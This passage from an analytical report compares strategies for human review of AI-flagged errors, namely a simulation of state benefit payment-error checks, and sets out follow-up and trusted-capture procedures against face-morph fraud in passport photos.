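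The simulation used federal records of past payment errors and compared three strategies. In the first, reviewers check only the possible errors that an AI system has flagged. In another, they receive no flags and search for errors in the cases that a statistical model ranks as riskiest. The combined strategy has them check all the flags, then search the cases that have none. The main assumptions were:

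- The AI system flags 80% of the errors that are visible in a case file, but none that leave no trace there, such as income the applicant never reported.
- 80% of flags are correct.
- Reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the system flags, and spend five minutes on each flag.
- When they search one part of a case without a flag, such as earned income, they have a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in it, and they spend ten minutes.
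- Each success or failure is independent of the others.

Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia started at or above the 6% threshold. Checking flags alone brought 19 of these 27 below it, risk-based review brought 25, and the combination brought 26. Where risk-based review and the combination both succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

Under these assumptions, checking flags alone, which is a form of confirmation, corrects at most 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the visible errors and none of the invisible ones. That was enough for California but not for Massachusetts. The result also depended heavily on which errors the AI system could detect. When Chohlas-Wood shortened or lengthened the list of detectable errors, the number of successes ranged from 14 to 27 for flags alone, but only from 25 to 27 for flags combined with ordinary review.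 Ordinary review therefore protects an agency that has overestimated what its software can detect.

The combination can still miss errors, because reviewers who have checked the flags in a case do not search the rest of it. A false flag about rent could keep them from finding an error in the applicant's wages. When reviewers in the simulation could also search the unflagged parts of these cases, in order of risk, all 27 jurisdictions succeeded, though usually at a higher cost.

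The main weakness is the assumption that reviewers' success rate stays at 50% when the AI system raises no flag. Chohlas-Wood tested higher rates but not lower ones. If reviewers relaxed when they saw no flag and their success rate fell to 25%, they would correct about half as many errors in those cases. The AI system's 80% detection rate is also an assumption, not a test result.

### Gathering new evidence after an alarm

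An examiner who looks again at a flagged photo has only the same image to judge, and a good morph may show no visible traces. The procedure that Ngan and Grother suggest after a single-photo detector raises an alarm soon moves on to other evidence:

1. Look for visible traces of blending.
2. Read the data stored in the image file. The date or location may contradict the applicant's account, or the file may name a morphing program, although a careful forger would remove such clues.
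3. For a renewal, retrieve every earlier photo under the claimed identity. Compare the new photo with each of them, using a two-photo detector, a face matcher and a human examiner, and search the database for other people who match.
4. Reject the application, keep the documents as evidence of possible fraud, and ask for a new photo from a trusted source.
5. If possible, have the applicant come to a trusted site for a live photo.

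When a two-photo detector raises an alarm at a border, officers can compare scars, moles and ear shape, run a single-photo detector, and take a new photo.

Under this procedure, an examiner who still has doubts can ask for a better photo without proving that the first one is a morph. If this raised the share of flagged morphs that the office stops from 80% to 95%, the share of all morphs that get through would fall from 42.4% to 31.6%. No follow-up procedure could reduce that share below 28%, because the detector passes 28% of morphs and these never trigger a follow-up.

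Ngan and Grother also suggest running several checks on an application photo and requiring the applicant to appear in person if all of them indicate a morph. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but increases misses. If two independent detectors each caught 72% of morphs, 52% of morphs would trigger both detectors and 92% would trigger at least one. Real detectors tend to miss the same morphs, so both figures would be closer to 72%. An office that can easily offer appointments could call applicants in after a single alarm, and require agreement only before accusing someone of fraud.

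### Trusted photos

An agency needs less detection if it controls how applicants' photos are taken. Ngan and Grother call keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences. They place most trust in live photos taken in front of a trained attendant. To spare applicants a long journey, an agency can authorise certified photographers in places such as town halls and post offices to take the photos and send them directly to the agency. Secure booths and phone apps are more convenient but easier to deceive.

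Suppose trusted capture prevented 90 of the 100 morphs in the example. Even if the office then relied on confirmation and let through 42.4% of the remaining 10, it would accept only about 4 morphs. Without trusted capture, the detector and examiner together would have to stop 96% of morphs to match that. The reasons trusted capture fails, such as a bribed photographer, also tend to differ from the reasons detection fails, so the same morphs are less likely to get past both.

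With so few morphs left, only about 7% of alarms would be correct, down from 42%, if the office kept running the detector on every photo at the same threshold. It could avoid many of the false alarms by using the detector mainly on photos from less trusted sources. Border agencies would still need their own checks for years, because a ten-year passport issued with a morph before the change remains usable until it expires.
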